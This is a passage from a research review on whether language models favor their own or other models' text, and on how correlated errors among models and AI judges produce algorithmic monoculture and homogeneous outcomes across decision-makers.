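Because the same five models wrote and chose, the experiment can also show whether a selector likes its own text more than other selectors do. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, rebuilt all 75 combinations of writer, selector and kind of item from the researchers' public records, which contain 21,828 valid choices. He fitted

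share = μ + writer effect + selector effect + γ · [own text]

to each kind of item. This is Awuni and colleagues' decomposition with a single interaction, for a model's own text, and the selector effect here is a general lean toward model-written text. In a full grid like this, γ is the average share for the five pairings in which a model saw its own text, minus the average for the other twenty. The last column of the table comes from a second fit with a term for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judging each other's text.

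| Items | Own text | Other models' text | γ in points (95% interval) | Same-developer term in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 78.8% | 77.5% | +1.3 (−2.6 to 5.3) | −1.2 |
| Papers | 60.5% | 61.5% | −1.0 (−4.6 to 2.7) | −1.6 |
| Films | 67.4% | 62.0% | +5.4 (−1.3 to 12.1) | −3.9 |
| All three | | | +1.9 (−0.8 to 4.6) | −2.2 |

Żatuchin then tested whether a γ this large could arise by chance. He recomputed γ for each of the 120 ways to match five selectors with five writers, treating each matching as the true one. Seventeen of the 120 gave a combined γ at least as large as the real one (p = 0.14). In 4 of the 15 combinations of writer and kind of item, the model that wrote the text had the strongest preference for it, compared with the three expected by chance.

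The selectors' agreement was much more striking. All five chose the product with GPT-4's description over the one with a human's between 77% and 95% of the time, and the product with GPT-3.5's description between 55% and 76% of the time. Every selector, including GPT-3.5 itself, favored GPT-3.5's text over human text by less than it favored GPT-4's, so the shared taste is partly a taste for particular writers.

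The pairing is the right unit of analysis, because a few hundred choices from one unstable selector amount to one noisy observation. When Żatuchin instead treated each choice as independent, the conclusion changed, and the combined own-text effect looked highly significant (z = 3.9). But the results varied about four times as much between pairings as random variation in single choices would produce. For example, when GPT-3.5 chose between GPT-4's film summaries and human ones, three runs of the same test gave 54%, 66% and 70%, and the number of invalid answers rose from 22 to 94 to 142.

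### Position bias and the limits of the null result

The selector chose the text listed first between 11% and 92% of the time in the 27 of 75 combinations where this was recorded. Żatuchin dropped the items on which a selector picked the same position in both orders, which changed the model text's share by 14.5 points on average and 42 points at most.

Position bias could hide a model's preference for its own text if the bias were stronger when the model sees that text. This happened with Llama 3.1 70B. Position decided its choice for 72% of the products whose descriptions it had written, against 26% of the rest, which lowered its apparent preference for its own text from 83% to 63%. Averaged over the four sets of results that allow this comparison, position decided about as many items for own text as for other text (42% and 41%). But four sets, one with a difference as large as Llama's,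 are weak evidence that position bias is unrelated to authorship. Żatuchin's figures for all 75 combinations also still include the choices decided by position.

In Żatuchin's simulations, the experiment had a 97% chance of detecting a true own-text premium of 5 points in the combined data, and an 80% chance of detecting one of 3.4 points. For films alone, the chance of detecting a 5-point premium was only 42%. His upper bound on the premium is about 4 points, and the data can't distinguish a preference smaller than that from none.

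The experiment provides much less evidence about related models. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are its only two models from the same developer, so each kind of item has only two related pairings. The negative same-developer term could reflect the difference in ability between the two models as easily as anything about OpenAI. It doesn't contradict the family lifts of 3 to 8 points that Awuni and colleagues measured with four families.

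Żatuchin runs Rankfor.AI, a company that measures how AI systems describe brands and sells those measurements. He discloses that the question bears on his business, since it matters to a company's marketing whether one text can please every model. Anyone can check his arithmetic using the public counts, but his business interest could still have influenced which analyses he ran. All five models date from 2023 or 2024.

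As with Chae and colleagues' judges, an average near zero could hide a strong preference in one or two models. TRAILS, a research institute on AI and society with members at the University of Maryland, describes a résumé-screening study with a different outcome in *AI Hiring Tools May Favor Their Own Work, UMD Study Finds*. Models in that study favored résumés they had generated themselves over both human résumés and those of competing models. Żatuchin cites the study among those that found uneven self-preference, strongest in a few leading models. His single γ for all five selectors can't show such differences between models.

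### Passages written from memory

Models favor their own text and text from related models much more strongly when they decide which text to believe than when they choose a product. In *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2024) gave a model a question and two short passages, one from Wikipedia and one that a model had written as background for the question. They kept only questions for which the two passages led to different answers and exactly one answer was right.

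When the Wikipedia passage was right, a model that also saw its own wrong passage gave the right answer no more than about 22% of the time. It had answered all of these questions correctly from the Wikipedia passage alone. The researchers measured the bias as

bias = (g − r) / (g + r)

where g is the share of answers that match the generated passage and r the share that match the retrieved one. It runs from −1, for a model that always follows the retrieved passage, to 1.

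Tan and colleagues had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2 each read passages written by all four models. Żatuchin fitted his formula to one of the resulting grids and found γ = 0.148 (p = 0.042, the smallest p-value possible with four models). When he added a family term, the estimates were 0.203 for a model's own text and 0.163 for a relative's, but the latter was not significant (p = 0.17). Llama 2 7B even relied more on the 13-billion-parameter version's passages than on its own.

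These estimates have to be halved to compare them with the product results, because the generated passage's share of the answers that match either passage is (1 + bias) / 2. That gives about 7 points for γ in the simple fit, and about 10 points for a model's own text and 8 for a relative's in the fuller fit. All three are still well above Żatuchin's 1.9.

Żatuchin's explanation is that a model's own passage restates its beliefs. A model writing background from memory includes whatever it has memorized, errors and all. When it later reads the passage, the text matches what it would have answered anyway, and a related model with the same misconceptions would agree too. A preference for its own text can't be separated from a preference for text it agrees with. For products and papers, the writer worked from a feature list or the paper itself, so its beliefs had little influence on the text.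 Films are the exception, since the models wrote the plots from memory. They also had the largest own-text premium, 5.4 points, which fits this explanation, although the film results were also the noisiest.

One of Tan and colleagues' checks counts against the idea that readers favor generated passages because those passages match their own answers. They asked each reader the questions without any passage and kept only those on which its answer differed from the answers in both passages. For GPT-3.5, that left 457 of 857 questions on which its answer contradicted both the incorrect passage it had generated and the Wikipedia passage. The bias toward generated passages barely changed. The published figures also allow a small comparison of the extra preference GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B showed for their own text. On one set of questions this premium was 0.13 before the filter and about 0.115 after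 it, and on the other it was 0.11 both times.

So agreement with a firm belief can't fully explain the premium. A weaker version of that explanation is still possible, because a model that gives one answer when asked directly and another when writing background has no settled belief and may find either answer plausible. The premium may also come from familiar wording. The questions also differ between pairings, because the filters depend on what each reader and writer got wrong, which makes the grid a less clean comparison than Laurito and colleagues'.

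Much of the bias toward generated passages comes from features that would attract any reader, regardless of who wrote the passages. The generated passages repeated more of the question's words, and they were complete, whereas the retrieval system had cut the Wikipedia passages at a fixed length. When the researchers also cut off the generated passages, GPT-3.5's bias fell from 0.75 to 0.48 and Llama 2 13B's from 0.61 to 0.22 on one set of questions.

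### Rules for pleasing a search engine

Shared taste also appears in how models use web pages. Wu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively*, built simple answer engines on small models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku). Each engine received a question and five web pages and wrote an answer that cited them. The researchers scored each page by how much of the answer cited it and how early the citations appeared. For each question, a language model explained why the highest-scoring page was more visible than the lowest-scoring one. Further prompts condensed tens of thousands of these explanations into a short list of rules.

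According to Żatuchin, 79% to 84% of the rules were common to the three engines, and the engine-specific part added 1% to 8%. Wu and colleagues stress the differences, reporting that rules learned for one engine consistently worked better on it than common rules did. Both can be right if the engines share most rules and the few specific ones still help. Some of the overlap may come from the method, since a language model that explains and merges the observations could add its own idea of a good page to all three lists. The study also concerns what a page contains and doesn't compare human with model authors.

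### Models that write alike

Models from different developers also write alike, which would help explain why they favor each other's text. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, had 25 models answer 100 open-ended questions 50 times each. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured how similar the lists were, with 1 meaning identical. The average similarity between two models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 was about as similar to OpenAI's GPT-4o (0.81) as to Alibaba's Qwen-Max (0.82). When asked to describe a line of slim iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both produced phrases such as "Elevate your iPhone with our". A selector choosing between product listings would often see such phrases, whichever company's model wrote them.

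These similarities are hard to interpret without a baseline. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 between answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same question. The bottom of Jiang and colleagues' range is therefore about the similarity to expect from two answers with different ideas. Their answers still passed a similarity of 0.8 two to three times as often as the different-idea pairs did. Neither study has a matched set of human answers, so nobody knows how much less alike people's answers would be.

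Jiang and colleagues' best-known example concerns metaphors about time, which they describe as forming two visual clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues had a model label the comparison in each answer. In 2,150 answers that Jiang's group supplied from 43 open models, 90.2% used the river and 3.3% used weaving. In 750 new answers by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI models, 80.5% used the river, followed by many rarer images. The river was the only dominant metaphor in both sets. But time was among the least varied of the twelve topics Schaeffer's group tried, so the example exaggerates how alike models are.

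A model's answers still resemble each other more than chance would predict. Jiang and colleagues found that the 50 most similar answers to a question came from about 8 of the 25 models on average, whereas 50 answers drawn at random from all 1,250 would come from about 22.

If judges prefer text to which they assign high probability, as Wataoka and colleagues proposed, this common style would lead even unrelated models to prefer model-written text. The open-weight models that made choices in Laurito and colleagues' experiment could be used to test this directly. One could compute the probabilities that Llama, Mixtral and Qwen each assign to the human-written and model-written descriptions, and check whether the difference predicts their choices.

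### Shared taste beside family favoritism

Models' preference for GPT-4's product descriptions exceeded people's by 53 percentage points, about eight times Awuni and colleagues' average family lift of 6.7. For film summaries, the excess was only 12 points for GPT-4's text and zero or slightly negative for GPT-3.5's. Percentage points distort these comparisons because a preference of fixed strength moves a share less when the share is already near 0 or 100%. Converting each share p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), corrects for this. The excess for GPT-4's text is then about 2.7 for products, 0.8 for papers and 0.5 for films, compared with Awuni and colleagues' coefficient of 0.3 for a related model.

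The two measurements also use different baselines. Laurito and colleagues compare models' choices with people's. Awuni and colleagues' column comparison cancels any taste that all the judges share, so a family lift is in addition to that shared taste and doesn't measure it. Laurito and colleagues also paired human text with model text, while Awuni and colleagues paired texts from two models. When both texts come from models, a general preference for model writing can't favor either one. This leaves differences between the writers, such as the advantage GPT-4's text had over GPT-3.5's with every selector.

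Only Żatuchin's analysis allows a like-for-like comparison. It found an own-text premium of at most about 4 points, while the five selectors and people differed by 41 to 59 points on GPT-4's product text. The analysis did not measure favoritism toward text from related models. To measure all three effects together, a study would need several models from each developer and human text for the same items. According to Żatuchin's power calculations, adding models helps more than adding trials, since eight models with 200 choices per pairing would detect a 5-point own-text premium about as reliably as five models with 3,000.

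No one has run such a study yet, but which effect matters more should depend on whether one or both sellers use chatbots. If only one does, the buyer's model tends to prefer that seller's listing, whichever company made the model. If both do, that advantage mostly cancels, and a few points of favoritism toward a related model's text could decide a close choice.

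## Algorithmic monoculture and the measurement of excess agreement

Models from different companies share a preference for model-written text, which is a recent case of an older worry that many decisions will all be biased in the same direction. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) uses the term algorithmic monoculture to mean that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Researchers also apply it to decision-makers whose systems differ but share a component, such as two hiring tools built on one base model. The name comes from farming, where a single pathogen can destroy a region's harvest if every field grows the same crop.

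### Three meanings of one word

Kleinberg and Raghavan model two firms that each hire one candidate. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or with an algorithm from the market's only vendor. Firms that use the algorithm get identical rankings. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that sharing an algorithm can lower the overall quality of hiring. Their model combines a shared component, agreement between decision-makers and a market with few suppliers. People now use "monoculture" for any of these, although each can occur without the others.

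Suppose a hundred employers use the same free program to extract dates and job titles from résumés, and each then applies its own criteria. An applicant whom one employer rejects may well suit another, even though both use the same program. No supplier can cut off the employers' access, since anyone can run the program.

Models with no known common component can also agree more than they should. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) compared the errors of nine models from seven developers. The two models whose errors correlated most strongly were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from competing companies, Anthropic and Google, though their pretraining text probably overlaps.

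If one company trained a separate model for each bank in a country on that bank's own lending records, the banks' decisions might agree no more than those of unrelated lenders. But if the company went bankrupt, every bank would lose its supplier at the same time.

The ambiguity goes back to the 2021 paper, whose introduction also describes monoculture as the idea that choices and preferences become homogeneous when algorithms curate them. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a review of research on arbitrariness in machine learning, quotes this as the definition. It lists monoculture beside "generative monoculture", which means that a model's outputs for a task are less varied than the human-written data it learned from.

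Each meaning calls for different evidence. Records of how developers built their models can show shared components, and market shares can show dependence on a few suppliers. Excess agreement has to be measured from the models' answers, and measuring it requires deciding how much agreement to expect.

### How often two models make the same mistake

Two good models agree on many questions because both are right. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) therefore looked only at multiple-choice questions that both models got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong option. They used answers from two public leaderboards, Hugging Face's and Stanford's HELM. They estimated how much this agreement rises when the two models share a developer or a base architecture, and when both are more accurate.

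| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer when both err | 42.3% | 60% |
| Expected if wrong answers were random | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Added by a shared developer | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Added by a shared base architecture | 7.6 points | not estimated |
| Added when both models are one standard deviation more accurate | 5.0 points | 13.5 points |

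The last row sums three of Kim and colleagues' coefficients, one for each model's accuracy and one for the combination. On Hugging Face, where most models are open and many descend from one another, a shared developer and architecture together add about 14 points. On HELM a shared developer adds very little, and accuracy matters about six times as much. The published standard errors are tiny, but the true uncertainty is probably larger because each model appears in dozens or hundreds of pairs, so the pairs are not independent.

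Some individual pairs of models agreed almost completely on wrong answers, which the averages do not show. When two of Meta's Llama models both missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 97% of the time, as one would expect when one is a language model and the other adds vision to a related model. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 both missed some 3,000 questions, about 22% of the test, and chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of them. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated relationship between these two models. An undisclosed connection or a mix-up in the records seems more likely than two companies independently reaching the same errors.

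Shared errors also distort grading. Kim and colleagues treated one model's answers as the answer key and scored the other models against it. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, and underrated more accurate ones. This pattern follows from arithmetic. Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 questions right and a weaker model gets 60. Both are wrong on 15 questions and give the same wrong answer to 9 of them. The judge accepts those 9 answers but rejects the weaker model's correct answers to the 5 questions that only the judge got wrong, so the weaker model scores 64. Suppose a better model gets 90 right, and it and the judge are both wrong on only 5 questions, giving the same wrong answer each time. The judge accepts those 5 answers but rejects 15 correct ones, so the better model scores only 80.

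Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions and compared the ratings with human ones. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the deviations from the human rating correlated at about 0.65. This figure is harder to interpret than the leaderboard results because both deviations are measured from the same human rating, so any human error appears in both. If the human's errors and each model's errors were equally large and all independent, the deviations would still correlate at 0.5.

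### Do better models err more alike?

Goel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about accuracy using CAPA, their measure of functional similarity. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy, then compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Average similarity rose with accuracy on MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, and within the subject categories of each. The trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models. Models with a different architecture, such as Mamba, did not seem to add much variety.

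Goel and colleagues left out pairs from the same developer so that distillation and repeated training of one model would not create the trend. This does not remove related models from different developers, such as those that result when DeepSeek trains Qwen and Llama models on R1's output. Developers commonly use other companies' model outputs in instruction tuning, which could explain some of the stronger trend among tuned models.

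Errors in the answer key could also create part of the trend. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 MMLU-Pro questions that all 37 of its models missed. All 37 models chose the same "wrong" option on one question, and 36 of them did on six others. In six of these seven questions, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Such cases are rare, but they matter more as models improve. If 3 keys in 100 are wrong and a weak model misses 40 questions, bad keys account for at most 7.5% of its recorded errors. For a strong model that misses 10, they could account for 30%, and other strong models would be marked wrong for the same answers.

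### How much agreement should independent models show?

A null model is the assumed pattern of agreement among independent models, and excess agreement is any agreement beyond it. In Kim and colleagues' null model, every wrong option is equally likely, but real test questions often include one tempting wrong answer. Suppose that answer attracts three-quarters of all wrong answers on a four-option question, and the other two wrong options split the rest equally. Two models that err independently will then choose the same wrong answer in about 59% of the cases where both are wrong (0.75² + 2 × 0.125²), which is close to the 60% that Kim and colleagues found on HELM.

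Kim and colleagues acknowledge that questions differ in difficulty, that some wrong answers are closer to correct than others, and that accurate models may prefer the closer ones. Some tests probably contain many such answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Differences in difficulty can make independent models look correlated even when the test records only right and wrong. Suppose half the questions are easy, and each of two models has a 95% chance of getting one right. The other half are hard, and the chance is 25%. Each model is then right 60% of the time overall. If their results on each question are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on 90.5% of the easy questions and 62.5% of the hard ones, an average of 76.5%. A null model based only on their accuracy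 predicts 52% agreement (0.6² + 0.4²). The correlation between their errors across the whole test is 0.51.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tested how much this matters in the leaderboard data. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing, which estimates the chance that model j gets item i right as

P(right) = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the item is, aᵢ is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. They treated each answer option as a separate item, which a model gets "right" by choosing the correct option or avoiding a wrong one. This turned HELM's 14,042 questions into 56,168 items and let the null model account for tempting wrong options as well as hard questions. For each item they subtracted the predicted probability from the model's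 actual result, and measured how strongly these differences correlated between models.

When Jo and colleagues set all items to the same difficulty, the models looked at least as correlated as they do under the null models of Kim and Goel. Letting difficulty vary across items shrank the excess agreement substantially on both leaderboards and turned some strongly positive correlations slightly negative.

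The slightly negative values probably come from the estimation method, not from a tendency of models to give different answers from one another. The method estimates an item's difficulty from the same answers it is used to explain, so the prediction errors on each item roughly cancel out across the models. If some models do better than predicted, others must do worse, which pushes the average correlation a little below zero.

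Goel and colleagues asked whether hard questions could explain why better models are more alike. They concluded that difficulty was not a significant confounder, because similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. Jo and colleagues asked a different question, how much of the agreement remains once every item has its own difficulty, so both findings can be true.

### The choice of models to compare

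Any estimate of difficulty depends on the models tested. Jo and colleagues repeated their HELM analysis using only OpenAI's models, which probably share designs and training data, and found almost no excess correlation among them. When they added other companies' models, the estimated correlation among the OpenAI models rose.

The method had treated the OpenAI models' shared successes and failures as evidence of how hard the questions were. If every model in the comparison misses a question, the question looks hard, even if models from elsewhere would find it easy. The same thing happened in a controlled experiment in which Jo and colleagues trained 40 random forests, small programs that combine many decision trees, to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. Analyzed alone, the forests seemed uncorrelated. Their correlation appeared only after the researchers added two other types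 of program and 25 artificial models that succeeded at random. Jo and colleagues conclude that monoculture is hardest to measure when it is strongest.

Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible null model can account for any pattern of agreement. The proof gives each question a hidden type that specifies which models will get it right. Once the type is known, every model's result is certain, so no correlation remains. For example, suppose two models are copies of each other and are right half the time. If half of the questions are of the type "both right" and half are of the type "both wrong", the models count as independent given the type, and the null model attributes their agreement to the questions rather than to copying. The leftover correlations in the leaderboard data also moved toward zero as the null model gained more dimensions of ability.

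Jo and colleagues offer two readings of the HELM result and say they cannot tell which is correct. If difficulty is a legitimate explanation for agreement, the HELM models may not form a monoculture. Alternatively, the models may be so alike that the data contain too little disagreement to reveal one.

They therefore recommend that researchers choose a diverse set of models and questions, and decide from theory which causes of agreement the null model may explain away. Researchers should then repeat the analysis with every reasonable null model and, if the results conflict, look for an interpretable reason.

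Jo and colleagues fit a null model with two dimensions of ability to both the HELM and Hugging Face leaderboards. The HELM models still fell along a single line that tracked overall accuracy, so that result was inconclusive. The Hugging Face models formed two clusters that did not match differences in skill by subject but did seem to match the models' developers or families. Jo and colleagues therefore reject the two-dimensional null model for Hugging Face, since its extra dimension would absorb the effect of common origin, and conclude that some monoculture exists there.

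That conclusion is reasonable for anyone studying lineage, because they want to measure common origin. It also suggests that comparing related with unrelated pairs is safer than averaging over all pairs. Tempting options and hard questions affect both kinds of pairs on the same test, so they can't easily explain why models with a common developer or architecture agree more. This objection applies much more strongly to the 60% average on HELM and to the finding that accurate models make more similar errors.

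### What correlated errors do to a panel of judges

The cause of the agreement matters less to someone who relies on a panel of judges. If nine judges all miss a flaw because it is hard to see, the panel misses it too. The effective number of judges measures how much reliability the panel loses through such shared errors.

Suppose that n judges' errors have the same variance σ² and that every pair has correlation r. The variance of the panel's average error is σ²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n. The average of m independent judges would have variance σ² / m, and setting the two equal gives

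m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With nine judges and r = 0.5, the effective number is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.5), or 1.8. Adding judges soon helps very little, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r, which is 2 here. A hundred such judges have an effective number of 1.98. The formula comes from survey sampling and describes averages, so it is only an approximate guide to majority votes.

Several studies from 2026 estimate r for language models. Kohli's nine judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied a main group of ten judges. Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026), in *SynthAVE*, had seven models each check product details for Amazon with three different prompts. *RoPoLL* (2026) measured 13 judges on three collections of rated answers.

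| Study | Judges | Average correlation | Effective number | Ceiling (1/r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| Scarinci and colleagues | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| *RoPoLL*, two collections with human ratings | 13 | 0.49 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| *RoPoLL*, one collection with GPT-4 ratings | 13 | 0.71 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The *RoPoLL* numbers may be too pessimistic. If its correlations include agreement about which answers are actually better, the formula treats some of the judges' correct agreement as duplication.

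In Kohli's study, the majority vote of a nine-judge panel matched the human majority on 72.0% of the 1,000 sentence pairs in the main dataset, against 71.8% for the best single judge. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, and on 29 of those they gave the same wrong answer. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would almost never have been unanimously wrong. On two other datasets the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points, although picking the best judge requires an answer key. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

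Kohli used the 100 human labels for each question to test whether question difficulty caused the shortfall. Differences in how much people disagreed explained only 6.8% of it, or 13.5% when the questions were divided more finely. Ten human labels per question were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, which implies correlations of about 0.08 to 0.17. The comparison somewhat favors people, because the majority human label defined the right answer.

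This does not contradict Jo and colleagues, who estimated difficulty from the models' own answers. Using human disagreement to measure difficulty has the advantage of not depending on which models are on the panel, but it can't detect questions that are easy for people and hard for models. For example, Kohli's judges often reported contradictions where people found none. A researcher could treat this as difficulty or as shared bias, and that choice determines how much monoculture the data seem to show.

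Choosing judges from different developers did little to reduce the correlation between them. The two pairs of judges from the same developer correlated at about 0.44, against 0.39 for pairs from different developers, and the three most correlated pairs were all from different developers. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the average correlation rose and the effective number of judges fell to 1.93. With only two same-family pairs, the study provides little evidence about the effect of family. The gap between same-family and other pairs was larger, at 0.11, on a separate test of choosing the better of two answers, so family may matter more when judgments depend more on taste. Hossain and colleagues also found stronger dependence among accurate frontier judges, including those from different companies.

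A panel with a low effective number can still be worth using. Scarinci and colleagues' 21 configurations were equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes, but their majority agreed with the study's reference labels 95.0% of the time, and no single configuration did better. Three different models with one prompt each reached 91.8%, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts. Errors correlated at 0.53 between prompts for the same model and 0.34 between different models.

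The reference labels favor that panel, however. For 88.9% of products, the majority agreed with the original label, and the researchers accepted it without review. Any single judge that disagreed with the majority on those products was automatically counted as wrong. An expert audited 400 of these labels and overturned 3%, so they were mostly sound, but the panel's lead over its best member is probably smaller than it looks.

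The Colombian law benchmark is a clearer case of a panel that failed to help. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, and *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* presents this as knowledge that the group has but voting cannot recover. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because on questions with four options, 15 models guessing at random would include at least one correct answer 98.7% of the time.

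Correlated errors also affect claims that one system is better than another. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, the difference between systems was statistically significant when they treated the judges as independent but not when they allowed for shared errors. They also found that the best way to combine votes depends on whether most judges share an error or only a small group does, and they recommend first using trusted examples to choose a method.

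Kohli calculates that cutting the correlation among nine judges from 0.39 to 0.20 would raise their effective number from 2.2 to 3.5, and Hossain and colleagues' ten judges are already close to that. Correlation also matters to whether sharing one system is bad in itself. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that one shared algorithm can be as accurate as many separate ones if it combines the estimates of many models. In its comparisons, a shared algorithm of this kind chose the best candidates, with separate algorithms close behind and an ordinary shared algorithm further back. Its advantage comes from pooling independent estimates, and nine models as correlated as Kohli's judges would supply the equivalent of little more than two independent estimates.

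## Outcome homogenization and its costs

Outcome homogenization means that the same people or texts receive the same outcome, especially rejection, from every decision-maker. Someone wrongly rejected by one system can usually try another, but if every system makes the same mistake, they have no alternative. Shared errors also harm those who rely on a panel of judges, because the panel becomes less accurate.

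### The homogenization ratio

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, compared how often every system fails the same person with how often this would happen by chance. For k systems, their measure is

H = (share of people whom all k systems fail) / (f₁ · f₂ · … · f_k)

where f₁ is the share of people whom system 1 fails, f₂ the share whom system 2 fails, and so on. A failure can be a wrong answer or an unjustified rejection. The denominator is the share of people whom every system would fail if the systems failed independently, so H = 1 means no excess.

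Suppose three lenders each wrongly reject 10% of creditworthy applicants. If their errors are independent, all three will reject 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of these applicants. If 2% are rejected by all three, the ratio of the observed rate to the expected rate is 20.

If the lenders all bought the same program, they would reject the same 10%, and the ratio would be 100. Each lender would be as accurate as before, so testing each one's accuracy would not reveal the change. The total would still be 30 wrong rejections per 100 applicants. With independent lenders, 27.1% of applicants get at least one wrong rejection, and nearly all of them can borrow elsewhere. Identical lenders would wrongly reject only 10% of applicants, but none of those people could get a loan from any of the lenders.

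The ratio's maximum depends on the systems' error rates. For three lenders that each reject 1% of applicants, the maximum is 10,000, so a ratio of 200 is far below the limit, though it can be near the limit for other sets of systems. The ratio also uses independent errors as its baseline, so cases that are hard for every system can push it above 1 even when the systems have nothing in common.

### Shared training data and shared base models

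Bommasani and colleagues tested their component-sharing hypothesis, that systems built from shared parts will fail the same people more often. They had reason to think such sharing was common in hiring, where a few vendors dominate. By 2021, one vendor, HireVue, had about 700 client companies, including over 30% of the Fortune 100.

To test the effect of shared data, the researchers trained simple models on records of 1,000 German loan contracts and a large US census survey. The models predicted different things about the same people, such as whether someone has a job and whether they have health insurance. In one condition all the models trained on the same examples, and in the other each model got its own examples from the same pool.

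Sharing the examples generally raised the ratio, while the models' error rates stayed almost the same. At some dataset sizes, though, separate examples gave equal or higher ratios. In the census data, homogenization was stronger for individuals than for racial groups, whose ratio stayed near 1, so an audit that compared only racial groups would have missed most of it.

The results for shared base models were mixed. In the image experiment, the models predicted whether a celebrity in a photograph was wearing earrings or a necklace. Some started from CLIP, which OpenAI had pretrained on images and text, and others were trained from scratch on the celebrity photographs. The models trained from scratch were the most homogeneous, the opposite of what Bommasani and colleagues expected. They suggest that these models all learned the quirks of one small collection, while CLIP's broader pretraining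 kept the others from doing so.

Among the models built on CLIP, linear probing gave consistently more homogeneous outcomes than full fine-tuning. Linear probing trains only a simple classifier on top of the base model and leaves the base model's weights unchanged, while full fine-tuning can change every weight.

The text experiment adapted the base model RoBERTa to four classification tasks, and probing again gave the highest ratio. A third method, BitFit, changes only 0.08% of the weights, yet its outcomes were no more homogeneous than those of full fine-tuning. The number of weights two products share is therefore a poor guide to how often they fail the same people. Because the four tasks used unrelated texts, this experiment could compare only groups, which the researchers formed by gender.

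These experiments imperfectly represent several lenders judging one application, because the systems in them performed different tasks. They also predate today's chatbots. Prompting a language model leaves its weights unchanged, so it seems closer to probing than to fine-tuning, but Bommasani and colleagues did not test prompting.

### Failures across commercial systems

In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) analyzed records of nine commercial services from companies including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM. The records covered three services for each of three tasks, on eleven datasets from 2020 to 2022. On every dataset, all three services failed on the same items more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

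The table covers five of the eleven datasets. The last three columns are calculated from the error rates that Toups and colleagues published.

| Task (dataset) | Best service's error rate | All three fail | Expected if independent | Ratio | Share of the best service's errors that the other two also make |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial emotion (EXPW) | 27.2% | 18.1% | 3.6% | 5 | 67% |
| Spoken commands (DIGIT) | 21.7% | 12.9% | 2.7% | 5 | 59% |
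| Spoken commands (AMNIST) | 1.5% | 0.2% | 0.001% | about 200 | 13% |
| Sentiment (WAIMAI) | 11.0% | 6.5% | 0.3% | 22 | 59% |
| Sentiment (IMDB) | 13.6% | 4.3% | 1.4% | 3 | 32% |

The last column is more useful than the ratio for someone looking for an alternative service, and the two rank the datasets very differently. AMNIST has by far the highest ratio in the table because its services rarely err, but when the best service fails a user, another nearly always works. On EXPW the ratio is only 5, yet switching would not help two-thirds of the people whom the best service fails.

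Improving one service did little for the people whom every service failed. When Amazon improved its sentiment service on WAIMAI between 2020 and 2021, it corrected 78 items that every service had misclassified, but it began misclassifying 78 others that its rivals already got wrong. Across all the improvements that Toups and colleagues studied, both rivals had also failed on 27% of the improving service's errors, but on only about 10% of the errors it fixed.

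That pattern could mean that the services share blind spots or that the remaining items are hard. Toups and colleagues found some support for difficulty. In a set of face images with ten human labels each, the services failed together more often when people disagreed about the emotion, but they also failed together on some images that people found clear. Difficulty alone would explain the results only if about a quarter of the items were around 3.5 times as hard as average. The researchers could not test whether shared components were responsible because the companies disclose too little about how they build their services. Their data therefore show homogeneous outcomes but not whether monoculture caused them.

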